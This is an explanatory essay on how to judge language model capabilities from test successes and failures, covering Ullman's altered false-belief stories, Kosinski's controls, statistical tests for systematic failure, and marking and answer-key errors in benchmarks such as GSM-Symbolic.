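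Failures are correspondingly weak evidence of safety. A model with the same 5 per cent success rate would fail 20 attempts in a row more than a third of the time. The tester may also have asked in the wrong way. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, which did better on hard problems when users asked it to write out its reasoning. Researchers discovered this only several months after the model's wide release, so anyone who had judged it by its failures before then would have underestimated it.

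Faghih and colleagues found newer evidence of the same effect. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 missed in the original wording, it answered 45 per cent correctly in at least one other wording. Quiz questions are very different from computer intrusion, and the paraphrases were ordinary ones, not designed to help. A tester looking for a dangerous capability or an attacker would search much harder for a prompt that works.

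*The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. We can't tell from one failed test whether a capability is latent or absent. Repeated failure across many prompts and methods makes absence more likely. But if outsiders can download the model and train it further, even the absence of a capability is only limited reassurance.

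A single success shows that a model has a capability only if the output works, which an expert or an experiment may have to confirm, and guessing is an unlikely explanation. It also matters how easy it is to try again after a failure. An attacker can test thousands of attacks on a private copy of a program without anyone noticing. But if an intrusion on a live network takes ten steps and one mistake sets off an alarm, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete all ten only 35 per cent of the time, so pass^k becomes the relevant measure again.

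### Do successes or failures teach more?

In a similar argument among linguists, some hold that children must be born with knowledge of grammar because what they hear is too limited to teach it to them. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) proposes using language models to test such claims. A researcher picks something children supposedly need in order to learn a grammatical rule, such as a certain kind of sentence, and removes it from a model's training data. If the model learns the rule anyway, its success is an existence proof, a single case showing that the rule can be learned without those sentences. As long as the model had no other advantage over a child, this means children don't need them either.

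A failure is harder to interpret. The model may have failed because of the missing sentences, or because it lacks other things that children have, such as sight, touch and people to talk to. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that a failure would be strong evidence if the model had every human advantage and more. They prefer successes because it is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it all of a child's.

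So far the successes have been modest. Warstadt and Bowman report results on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A model trained on about 30 billion words came within two percentage points of human performance in 6 of 12 categories. Models limited to 100 million words, at the upper end of what a child takes in before puberty, did so in at most 2.

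Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that failures are more informative. They argue first that a success means nothing if a model can easily pass the test without the capability being tested. They found that in BLiMP's items on subject-verb agreement, the verb always agrees with the first noun in the sentence. A model that followed the first noun would get every item right without any grasp of sentence structure. It would fail on "Near the senators, a niece is waiting", but BLiMP's agreement items don't include such sentences.

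Their other argument is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two clocks can show the same time even if one is digital inside and the other has gears. A model that matches people's judgments may therefore work unlike a person, whereas one that fails to match them is certainly not a good model of human thought. Kodner and colleagues concede that such a failure rules out only the particular model as trained. Another network, or the same one with different training, might do better.

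Their criticism of BLiMP weakens the existence proof, because a test that doesn't detect learning can't show that learning is possible. But a better test could repair the proof, and bad tests can produce misleading failures as well as misleading successes. The argument about clocks concerns a different claim. Warstadt and Bowman want to know whether a rule can be learned without some particular help, and one success is enough to show that it can, whatever the mechanism. Kodner and colleagues want to know whether the model is like a human mind, which a failure can rule out but a success does little to establish.

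The same distinction applies to tests of what models can do. A claim that something is possible needs only one sound success, so a failure counts less against it than against a claim that a model always succeeds or works by a particular method.

### What it is to have a capability

This leaves open which of the four claims the word "capability" ought to mean. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a philosophical answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model is an agent with intentions.

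Harding and Sharadin build up to this with an imaginary expert, Kevin, who can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict might be luck, so we want him to be right across a range of vases. If he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he hasn't lost his ability, and we should test him again in better light. For a language model, the lighting corresponds to background conditions such as the wording of the prompt and how the software picks each word.

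These two points suggest defining a model as able to do something if there are some conditions in which it does so reliably. Harding and Sharadin think most researchers have this definition in mind, but they reject it because a system can reliably get the right answer by doing something else. Kevin might have seen all the vases before and memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting them by how damaged they are, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. Either way, he would be right every time without detecting any forgeries. A model that has been told to always answer 57 will likewise give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding them. Their condition about trying is meant to exclude such successes.

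The invoice model might have only one known failure. It handled an invoice from February 2027 correctly, then got the altered item wrong when the company moved the dates to February 2028. Under this account, reliability alone doesn't rule out the capability, because one wrong item among 200 is compatible with reliable success. Harding and Sharadin set no fixed threshold for reliability, and they note that it depends on the capability. With hate speech, for instance, a single situation in which a model produces it may be cause for concern.

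The next step is to change the conditions. If the model gets the 2028 invoice right when the company asks it to list the days one by one, then on this account it has the capability, and the original prompt failed to bring it out. Something the item required besides calendar arithmetic may have interfered. If the model fails under every prompt the company can think of, its successes become suspect. It may have been counting days without allowing for leap years, which gives the right answer for most invoices by coincidence, as sorting by damage did for Kevin.

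Even then the model may have a narrower capability. Harding and Sharadin allow that if Kevin has memorised every vase he will meet in some environment, we might say he can detect forgeries there. By the same reasoning, the invoice model can count the days in any period that doesn't include 29 February.

The account's weak point is the condition about trying. A defender of the model could explain away every failure by saying the model hadn't tried, and then no result would count against the capability. The tester therefore needs evidence of trying that doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. If the model writes out the months, counts 28 days in February 2028 instead of 29, and adds up the days correctly, it has plainly attempted the task. Even this evidence is imperfect, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

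The company can act without settling the philosophical question. If it only needs the model for invoices from 2026 and 2027, neither of which is a leap year, it can keep using the model. It will have to fix or replace the model before 29 February 2028.

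## Writing altered test items: the false-belief stories

The company with the invoice model discovered the leap-year errors only because six of its 200 invoices happened to include 29 February. A tester who looks for such errors deliberately has to write altered items, and badly written ones can mislead. If an altered item is ambiguous, or differs from the original in several ways, nobody can tell why the model answered it wrongly.

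### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the tester starts with an invoice running from 10 February to 10 March 2027, and the model correctly answers 28 days. The answer stays the same if the tester changes the customer's name, but moving the invoice to 2028 makes it 29, because the period then includes a leap day. The tester should write down the new answer and the reason for it before running the model, because anyone who has seen the model's reply can usually think of an argument for or against it. A tester who can't state the reason has found a flaw in the item and can fix it before the test.

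The altered item also needs a matched control, an item with the same change but without the feature under test. An invoice from 10 March to 10 April covers 31 days in both years. If the model gets the March invoice right in 2028 but the February invoice wrong, the leap day is the likely cause. If it gets both wrong, the problem isn't confined to leap days.

Changing a name, the wording or an irrelevant number leaves the answer the same. A model that fails after such a change depends on details that have nothing to do with the task, perhaps because it has memorised the original item. Moving the date to 2028 changes the answer. A model that copes with new names but still answers 28 has learned something that carries over to new invoices, but it ignores the fact that determines the answer. A new invoice number doesn't affect the answer, while new dates usually change it but leave the method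 the same.

A test that uses only one kind of change is too easy to pass. A model that answers "28 days" for every invoice from 10 February to 10 March will still be right however many times the customer's name is changed, and one that always answers "29 days" will get every leap-year version right. Both models will fail a test that includes both kinds of change.

### The popcorn bag and the cat in the basket

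The best-known altered items for language models come from false-belief tasks, which have two classic forms. In the unexpected-contents task, a child finds sweets in, say, a crayon box, then has to predict what someone who hasn't looked inside will think the box contains. In the unexpected-transfer task, the child hears that Sally put a marble in a basket and left the room, and that Anne then moved the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it.

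Kosinski's 2023 study used 20 new stories of each form. A research assistant who didn't know what Kosinski hoped to find wrote them in August 2021. The models' training data predated September 2021, so it is unlikely to include these exact stories.

In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski had the models complete three sentences. One was about what Sam finds when she opens the bag, to check that the model had followed the story. Another was about what she believes the bag is full of. In the third, Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model had to fill in what she loves eating.

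His best model at first was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2022. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It gave "popcorn" 100 per cent for the bag's contents, "chocolate" 99 per cent for Sam's belief about them, and "chocolate" 82 per cent for the food she loves.

In a story of the other type, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home without knowing what has happened. GPT-3.5 assigned "basket" a probability of 98 per cent, both as the place where John thinks the cat is and as the place where he will look for it.

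Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, list the scores Kosinski reported for successive models: 40 per cent for an early GPT-3, 70 per cent for its successor text-davinci-002, 90 per cent for text-davinci-003 and 95 per cent for GPT-4. The exact figures are slightly uncertain. When Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, ran Kosinski's code on GPT-3.5, they got an average of 85 or 87.5 per cent, depending on how they scored one story that the model answered correctly but in an unexpected format. Kosinski had reported 93 per cent.

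A more serious problem was that all 40 stories had a mistaken character. A model could have got full marks by applying the rule that people in such stories are always wrong.

### Ullman's eight changes

Ullman tested for this by altering the two stories so that the character should no longer be mistaken. He made four changes to each and used the same model and set-up as Kosinski.

In the first altered bag story, the bag is transparent. In the second, Sam can't read. In the third, a friend has already told Sam that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes the friend. In the fourth, Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself.

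The first altered cat story replaces the basket and the box with a glass chest and a clear plastic box. In the second, the cat sits on the basket and then on the box, instead of inside them, and John looks around the room when he returns. In the third, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. In the last, both men go out and come back, and the questions are about Mark, who moved the cat.

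In the table below, the first figure in each pair is the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the true contents or location, and the second is the probability it gave to the label or the old location. The second answer is correct only in the two original stories.

| Story | What does the character believe? | What does Sam love eating, or where will he look? |
|---|---|---|
| Bag, original | 0% / 99% | 14% / 82% |
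| Transparent bag | 0% / 95% | 58% / 36% |
| Sam can't read | 0% / 98% | 15% / 78% |
| Friend has told Sam | 2% / 97% | 13% / 81% |
| Sam wrote the label | 10% / 87% | 35% / 63% |
| Cat, original | at most 2% / 98% | at most 2% / 98% |
| Transparent containers | 0% / 94% | 2% / 90% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 0% / 97% | 25% / 74% |
| Mark has told John | 0% / 97% | 3% / 94% |
| Question about Mark | 1% / 99% | 43% / 54% |

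On the direct question about belief, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 87 per cent in all eight altered stories. On the second question, it favoured the wrong answer in seven. The exception was the transparent-bag story, where it gave "popcorn" 58 per cent and "chocolate" 36 per cent. Ullman at first reported a failure here too, because his prompt contained a stray double space. When the question was where Mark would look, the model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities.

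The original stories serve as controls, so the second column shows more than the number of failures. In the original bag story, the model gave 14 per cent to popcorn as the food Sam loves. Making the bag transparent raised that to 58 per cent, and having Sam write the label raised it to 35. Sam's inability to read and her friend's warning changed it by a single point. The model was therefore sensitive to some changes and hardly at all to others, but the direct question about belief didn't reveal this sensitivity. Its answers about the transparent bag are hard to read as a consistent view of Sam's mind, because it gave no probability to Sam believing that the bag contained popcorn but rated popcorn the most likely reason for her delight.

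GPT-3.5 still went wrong in two further versions that Ullman tried. In one, the cat's tail was sticking out of an opaque box and John looked carefully around the room. In the other, John himself had asked Mark to move the cat. The question about Mark is perhaps the most telling, because it adds no glass, phone call or new relation between cat and box, and Mark should be as easy to reason about as John. Ullman suggested that a model trained on many stories like Sally's might have learned that people look for things where they no longer are, and might apply this pattern to whoever the question is about.

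The eight altered stories vary in quality. The one in which Sam writes the label differs from the original in many small ways, as Ullman acknowledges. In the version where she can't read, "chocolate" is no longer the right answer, but neither is "popcorn", because she can't see into the bag and has no reason to believe that it contains popcorn. The story with the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, although Mark has told him what was going to happen. Writing down the reason for each expected answer would have revealed both problems.

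### From two stories to forty

Eight changes to two stories can't establish how often a model fails. Jones and colleagues object that Ullman neither extended his changes to a larger set of items nor tested them on people. Ullman had expected the first objection. He suggested some principles for generating more variations but deliberately published no generator or benchmark. Developers could train a model on the examples until it passed them, which would reveal nothing about what it had learned. He added that his own paper had probably contributed to this problem, and he apologized to future researchers.

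Shapira and colleagues built the larger test anyway, applying Ullman's changes to all 40 of Kosinski's stories wherever they fitted, up to four for each story. They also added versions of the container stories in which the label is correct. One researcher wrote each new item and another checked it. The test had 183 items, 110 about containers and 73 about moved objects. The models had to choose between stated answers.

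On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent of the questions about belief right. When someone had told the character about the move, it got 83.3 per cent. When the question was about the person who had moved the object, it got 68.8 per cent. It got none right when the containers were transparent, and none when the objects were placed on things instead of in them. The set has 53 altered items of this form, or about 13 for each of the four changes, so one or two odd stories can't explain the two zeros.

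The older text-davinci-002 did better on three of these changes, with 93.8 per cent on the questions about the other person, 71.4 per cent when "in" became "on", and 66.7 per cent on transparent containers. It could have done so without understanding more, because a model that often names the object's real location, whatever the character knows, will do badly on the original stories and well on altered ones where the character can see the object. GPT-4 did better than the older model on the originals and worse on changes that reverse their answer, which is what we would expect if it had learned how such stories usually end more thoroughly than why they end that way.

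The overall scores on the 183 items show none of this. They were 76 per cent for text-davinci-002, 79 for text-davinci-003, 70 for the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT, and 75 for GPT-4.

The results for transparent containers also hold in the stories about labels. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8 per cent of these right in the larger test. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and repeated the test with 14 stories and 20 answers per story. They also swapped the objects, so that each was sometimes the contents and sometimes the label, in case a model preferred one of the words. GPT-3.5 was right 22 per cent of the time and GPT-4 20 per cent. A model guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so these models were following the label rather than guessing.

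Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability to reason about minds, but not a robust one. They also proposed that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. This rule is too strict because it ignores slips and flawed items, and if people failed some of the tasks too, it would imply that they don't have theory of mind in general either.

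### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski answered Ullman's criticism in the February 2024 manuscript of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, for which he revised the stories and gave each one three controls in which the character's belief should be true. The revised popcorn story states that Sam doesn't open the bag or look inside. In the first control she looks inside, in the second the label is correct, and in the third a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains.

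Three simple rules that a model might use instead of tracking what Sam knows would give these results:

| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | Rule: Sam is always mistaken | Rule: Sam believes the label | Rule: Sam knows the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, closed bag | chocolate | right | right | wrong |
| Sam looks inside | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |
| Correct label | popcorn | wrong | right | right |
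| Cousin tells Sam | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |

Each of the three rules fails at least one version. Kosinski then made a reversed copy of each version, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped, and asked two questions about each of the eight stories, one about the contents and one about Sam's belief. In the matching controls for the stories about moved objects, the character watches the move, hears about it, or comes back to find that the object has stayed where it was. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly. A model guessing between the two snacks would do that about once in 65,000 attempts.

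Under the old scoring, text-davinci-003 solved 90 per cent of the tasks. This fell to 60 per cent after Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20 per cent after he added controls, which required the model to also answer correctly when a character was *not* mistaken. For this model, Kosinski's own experiment supports Ullman's suspicion. GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 75 per cent, which Kosinski took as a sign that its answers were robust.

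The new scoring also moved Kosinski closer to Ullman's view of how to weigh failures. A model now fails a task if it gets any of the sixteen questions wrong. A model with an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each question right would solve only about 72 per cent of the tasks, so GPT-4's 75 per cent could reflect systematic failures or only scattered slips. The comparison with six-year-olds is also inexact, because the children's average comes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies and, as Kosinski notes, studies of people usually score more leniently.

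His controls also leave out the change that had caused the most trouble, making the container transparent, though in some of them Sam looks into the bag. The GPT-4 of June 2023 solved 90 per cent of the container tasks, which required correct answers to the versions where Sam looks inside. Pi and colleagues tested a GPT-4 from the same month on transparent containers and found it right 20 per cent of the time, largely, they argue, because it failed to infer that someone looking at such a container would recognise what was in it. The two tests differ in other ways, including the wording of the questions, but a reader who saw only one would form a very different opinion of the model from a reader who saw only the other.

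Kosinski raises three objections to Ullman's method. The first is that Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight scenarios that the model failed. Kosinski compares the tasks a model can't solve to white swans and those it can solve to black ones. He argues that a few white swans don't prove there are no black ones or show the proportion of each. He is right about the proportion, which took the larger tests to find. But Ullman argued that a general method would also have handled the altered tasks, and he never denied that the model could solve some tasks.

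Kosinski adds that no experiment can prove the absence of an ability. His last objection, the most useful to someone writing test items, is that GPT-3.5 might have failed the transparent stories because it didn't understand transparency, just as poor children once failed an intelligence test question because they had never come across the word "regatta". This could explain two of Ullman's eight results, but not why the model's answer didn't reflect the friend's warning, or why it answered as if Mark had forgotten where he put the cat.

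In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) credit Kosinski with ruling out simple rules of thumb, but ask for further controls to test other explanations, such as associative learning. They follow the example of research on animals, where scientists have built up a case by excluding one alternative after another.

### What people do with the altered stories

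Ullman relied on his own judgment of what people would find easy when he called his alterations trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked that judgment in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving altered stories of this kind to 757 people. The GPT models did as poorly as in the earlier studies, but the people also failed half of the alterations.

The same researchers had written new false-belief stories that kept the logic of the published ones but used new characters and objects, which left the answer unchanged. The models' performance on these was nearly perfect, and only 5 of 51 people made an error, one each. Both models and people had trouble with the changes that should have altered a character's belief.

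Strachan and colleagues could not tell why people and models failed the altered stories. Both groups may have stuck to the familiar script, or they may have overlooked a physical fact, such as that a box was transparent. If people also fail an alteration, a model's failure on it is no evidence that the model lacks something people have. The models also failed some alterations that people passed, and those failures are still evidence of a difference. Under Shapira and colleagues' strict rule, many of the 757 participants would not have counted as having theory of mind.

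People make mistakes even on unaltered stories. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), people answered a written false-belief task correctly 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for the largest model tested. A model that scores 80 per cent is close to this human score, though it would look poor if we assumed that people always answered correctly.

The human score also depends on whom the researchers count. Jones and colleagues, who reused these data, explain that 1,156 people recruited online each received one story, and that the analysis kept only 613. Of the rest, 513 had given a wrong answer when asked where the object was at the beginning or the end. Excluding people who haven't read the story is reasonable if the aim is to learn what attentive people can do. But nobody discards a model's answers for inattention, so a report should give the number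 of people excluded along with the score.

### Rules for writing altered items

Jones and colleagues' stories are a good pattern to copy. There are 12 basic stories in 16 versions each, 192 in all. The versions differ in whether the character knows that the object has moved, which location is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence describes what the character thinks or where the character goes to fetch the object. Every combination occurs equally often, so a model that always names the last location mentioned, or always names the old location, will get exactly half of the answers right.

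Together with the experiments on the popcorn bag and the cat, this design supports a handful of rules:

- Start with items that the model gets right, and keep them in the test as controls. Without the original figure of 14 per cent for popcorn, nobody could have seen that the transparent bag changed the model's answer and the friend's warning didn't.
- Change one thing. If the change adds a sentence, write a control with an added sentence of about the same length. Pi and colleagues did this with two versions of a story in which the character recognises either what is inside the container or what is on its label.
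- Write down the expected answer and the reason for it before running the model. If the reason only rules out the old answer, as it does when Sam can't read, rewrite the item or accept "she doesn't know" as correct.
- Work out in advance how a few simple rules would score, such as always naming the label or always assuming that the character is mistaken. If one of them gets most of the items right, add versions in which it fails.
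- Ask about the same belief in more than one way, since GPT-3.5's answers about what Sam believed and what she loved eating came apart.
- Apply each change to a dozen or more different items, and give a separate score for each change.
- Try the items on people, with rules for excluding inattentive readers fixed beforehand, before calling any change trivial.

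## Telling a systematic failure from noise

A model that gets a well-written altered item wrong may only have slipped, and its defender can go further and argue that such failures prove nothing. People who plainly have a capability also make mistakes, like the readers who got 17 per cent of the false-belief tasks wrong. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model that usually gives the right answer will sometimes fail. If the error rate is above zero, a critic who keeps asking will eventually get a wrong answer, and will publish it and leave out the many right ones. The pass rate already includes such failures. The critic then explains what the failure reveals about the model, but people can find meaning in any random sequence.

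This is a good objection to an isolated failure. It doesn't explain a failure that recurs, so the tester has to find out whether this one does, and whether it comes from the model or from the test. Six things besides a missing capability commonly make a model look worse than it is:

| Source | How it produces a false failure | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | The model misses an answer it usually gets right | Ask the same item again |
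| Small test set | A few unlucky items move the score by several points | Add items and calculate an interval |
| Marking rule | The marking program misreads a right answer | Read the answers it marked wrong |
| Answer key | The model is right and the key is wrong | Solve the item independently |
| Output limit | The answer stops before its conclusion | Count unfinished answers and raise the limit |
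| Selective reporting | The tester shows the failures and omits the successes | Publish every item tried |

Random word choice and small samples cause noise in the strict sense, which more data reduces. But a faulty marking rule or answer key can produce the same wrong mark every time, so a recurring failure may be the tester's error rather than the model's.

### One failure in fifty

Suppose a model has the capability but fails on 2 per cent of items, and a tester tries 50 altered items once each. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 per cent. With 150 items it would be 95 per cent. A tester who tries 50 items is therefore likely to see a failure even though the model has the capability.

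The earlier calculation, in which one wrong answer moved the odds by a factor of 47.5, assumed that the tester had tried only one altered item. That factor does not apply if the tester tried 50 and kept the one that failed. The narrow method failed 95 per cent of altered items, so it would have failed 47 or 48 of the 50. One failure and 49 successes are therefore overwhelming evidence that the model is not using it.

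### Asking the failed item again

The tester can now repeat the failed item 20 times. If the model fails every time, slips can't explain it, because the chance of 20 slips in a row, at 2 per cent each, is about one in 10^34. The original failure doesn't count towards the 20, since the tester chose the item because of it. Even three new failures in a row would be hard to attribute to slips, with a chance of eight in a million. The remaining repeats help to estimate how often the model fails this item, which may be only half the time.

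Repeating a question is informative only if the model's answers can vary. Testers often switch off the random choice of words, so that the model takes the most probable word at every step. Twenty repeats may then produce the same answer twenty times. The tester should either leave the randomness on or read the probabilities directly, as Ullman did with GPT-3.5. If the model gives the wrong word a probability of 97 per cent, the tester can infer that repeated trials would nearly always produce it.

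Repeating an item tests the model only on that item. The model may have trouble with an unusual name in it, or the answer key may be wrong. To learn how a kind of change affects the model, the tester needs several items altered in the same way.

### A dozen new items

Suppose the model failed a word problem to which the tester had added a sentence containing an unneeded number. The tester then adds a similar sentence to 12 other word problems and keeps the originals as controls. The model gets all 12 originals right but only 6 of the altered versions.

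In six pairs, the model got one version right and the other wrong. If the added sentence made no difference, the wrong answer in each of these pairs would be equally likely to be on the original or the altered version. The chance that all six would be on the altered version is 1 in 2^6, or 1.6 per cent. Testers usually double this figure to allow for an effect in either direction, which gives 3.1 per cent. Statisticians call this an exact sign test, or McNemar's test. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Five such pairs, all in the same direction, would give 6.3 per cent, just above that threshold.

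The test doesn't need an estimate of the model's slip rate, which is the main reason to run the controls. If the tester knew that the model slips on 2 per cent of such items, the chance of six or more failures in 12 would be about one in 19 million.

A significant result means that the sentence probably matters, but it doesn't measure how much. For that the tester needs an interval, a range of failure rates that fit the data. The familiar "plus or minus" formula breaks down in small samples, since it gives a range of zero width when a model makes no mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids this. If the model fails a share p of n items, the 95 per cent interval runs between the two values of

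(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Failures | Observed failure rate | 95 per cent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 items | 0% | 0 to 24% |
| 6 of 12 items | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 60 of 120 items | 50% | 41 to 59% |
| 1 of 50 items | 2% | 0.4 to 10% |
| 20 of 20 repeats of one item | 100% | 84 to 100% |

A dozen items can expose a large weakness but will often miss a modest one. A model that fails 5 per cent of items when a sentence is added to them would still get all 12 right more than half the time. The tester would need 59 items for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Trying a dozen variations and finding no problem is therefore weak evidence that a model has a capability, as one failure in 50 is that it lacks it.

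### Choosing which failures to show

A tester who tries 20 kinds of change and applies the 5 per cent threshold to each has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one significant result even if none of the changes has any effect. The tester can use a stricter threshold, such as 5 per cent divided by 20. A simpler method is to use one batch of items to find the change that seems to cause trouble, measure its effect on a fresh batch, and report only the second measurement as evidence.

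Readers can make this correction only if the tester reports how much was tried. Ullman writes that he did not mean to give an exhaustive account of the cases he tried, and that he merged several into one. We therefore can't work out from his eight stories how many alterations GPT-3.5 handled correctly, though we do know it failed those eight, because he reports the probabilities. The later test used all 40 of Kosinski's stories, so we know how many were tried, and GPT-4's two zeros there can't come from selecting the worst stories.

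Selecting results can also make a model look better than it is, as when a company tries ten prompts and publishes only the score from the best one.

### When the fault is in the test

Ullman reported in a correction that a stray double space in the transparent-bag story raised the probability of "chocolate" as the food Sam loves from 36 to 53 per cent, which turned a right answer into a wrong one. Changing an answer because of an extra space is a weakness in the model, but not the one he was testing for. When the probabilities are nearly even, a small change in the prompt can easily reverse the answer, so any failure that rests on them is unreliable evidence that the model lacks the capability.

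Marking rules can distort results far more. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with lettered options. Their marking program read only the first character of each answer, which worked until they asked the models to reason before answering. The program then marked any answer that began with "The" or "Looking" as wrong, even if the model chose the correct letter at the end.

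For five models, average accuracy fell from 80 to 14 per cent, with relative drops of 72 to 88 per cent. The researchers then marked the same answers in two other ways and found that almost all of the drop came from the original marking method. A program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 94 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. Adding the words "Final answer:" to the end of each response and having the model supply one letter recovered 103 per cent.

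Repeating the items would have reproduced this false failure. One clue was that all five models scored below 25 per cent, the score a model would get by guessing among four options. A score below chance means that something other than ignorance is lowering it, though the cause could be the model's own behaviour, as when GPT-4 followed the label on a transparent container. Reading ten of the answers marked wrong would have shown whether the cause was the models' behaviour or a fault in the test.

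The search for phrases also failed when Qwen-2.5-7B repeated itself until it reached the output limit, because the program couldn't find the model's answer. The search gave the model 71 per cent, while the other repair gave it 90.

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen models 150 competition mathematics problems and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, the words and pieces of words that models produce one at a time. Of the 450 answers, 49 reached the limit before giving a conclusion. An ordinary score would have counted all 49 as mathematical errors. None of the same models' answers to 150 science questions stopped early, so the limit mattered only where the answers were long. If altered items prompt longer reasoning than their originals, more answers may reach the limit and be marked wrong for the same reason.

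Two DeepSeek models hit the token limit on 5 of 300 answers to the mathematics problems. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, all five answers finished, three right and two wrong. An unfinished answer therefore doesn't show whether the model can solve the problem, so a report should count it separately from right and wrong answers.

How the finished answers were marked mattered even more. Under the original marking program, the DeepSeek models scored 7.9 percentage points below the Qwen models on the mathematics problems. The researchers then had three other language models check answers that the program might have marked down unfairly, and counted an answer as right only if all three agreed. This put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead. The reversal shows that a ranking can depend on which failures researchers check. It doesn't establish that DeepSeek was better, because the check covered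 93 per cent of DeepSeek's failed answers at that limit but only 31 per cent of Qwen's.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If 2 per cent of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model will score about 98 per cent, and all of its recorded failures will be errors in the key. Vendrow and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), revised items from 15 popular benchmarks to remove such errors. Leading models still failed some elementary word problems afterwards, so the wrong keys had hidden real failures as well as creating false ones.

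When a computer generates altered items from a template, one wrong formula puts a wrong answer in the key for every version, which can look like a systematic failure by the model. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) guarded against this by checking that each template gave the original answer for the original numbers, reading ten generated versions of each, and reviewing by hand any question that fewer than two models got right.

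### Five thousand questions from a hundred templates

GSM-Symbolic became the centre of the best-known argument about noise in this field. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They took 100 of its questions, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 questions. In a further version they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and these are some of the scores:

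| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew attention to how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets and to the lower scores on new versions. They hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and couldn't reason logically.

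Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, re-analysed the published figures and argued that the variation between sets was to be expected. If a model has a 79 per cent chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 4 points, so scores from 71 to 87 would be ordinary. Gemma2-9b-it, which averaged 79.1 per cent, had a standard deviation of only 3. This is smaller than the formula predicts, probably because some templates are easy for a given model and others hard, which makes its score vary less from set to set.

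The lower averages are harder to dismiss as noise, but the comparison is weakened by the small number of original questions, 100 against 5,000 new versions. Gemma2-9b-it answered 87 of the 100 originals correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of 79.0 to 92.2 per cent. Its average on the new versions, 79.1 per cent, falls just inside that interval.

Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's two pass rates. The test calculates how often a gap at least as large would arise if the right and wrong answers were shuffled randomly between the two sets. For 21 of the 25 models, the gap was not significant. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

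Two of those four results look doubtful for another reason. In the published table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned counterpart have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions, although they scored 50 and 33 per cent on the originals. Llama3-8b and its counterpart also match on the new versions, after scoring 61 and 74 per cent on the originals. Different models are unlikely to have identical figures by chance, so somebody may have copied them from one row to the other. Gemma-7b's fall of 24 points and Llama3-8b's rise of 14, the two largest of the four changes, may be clerical errors.

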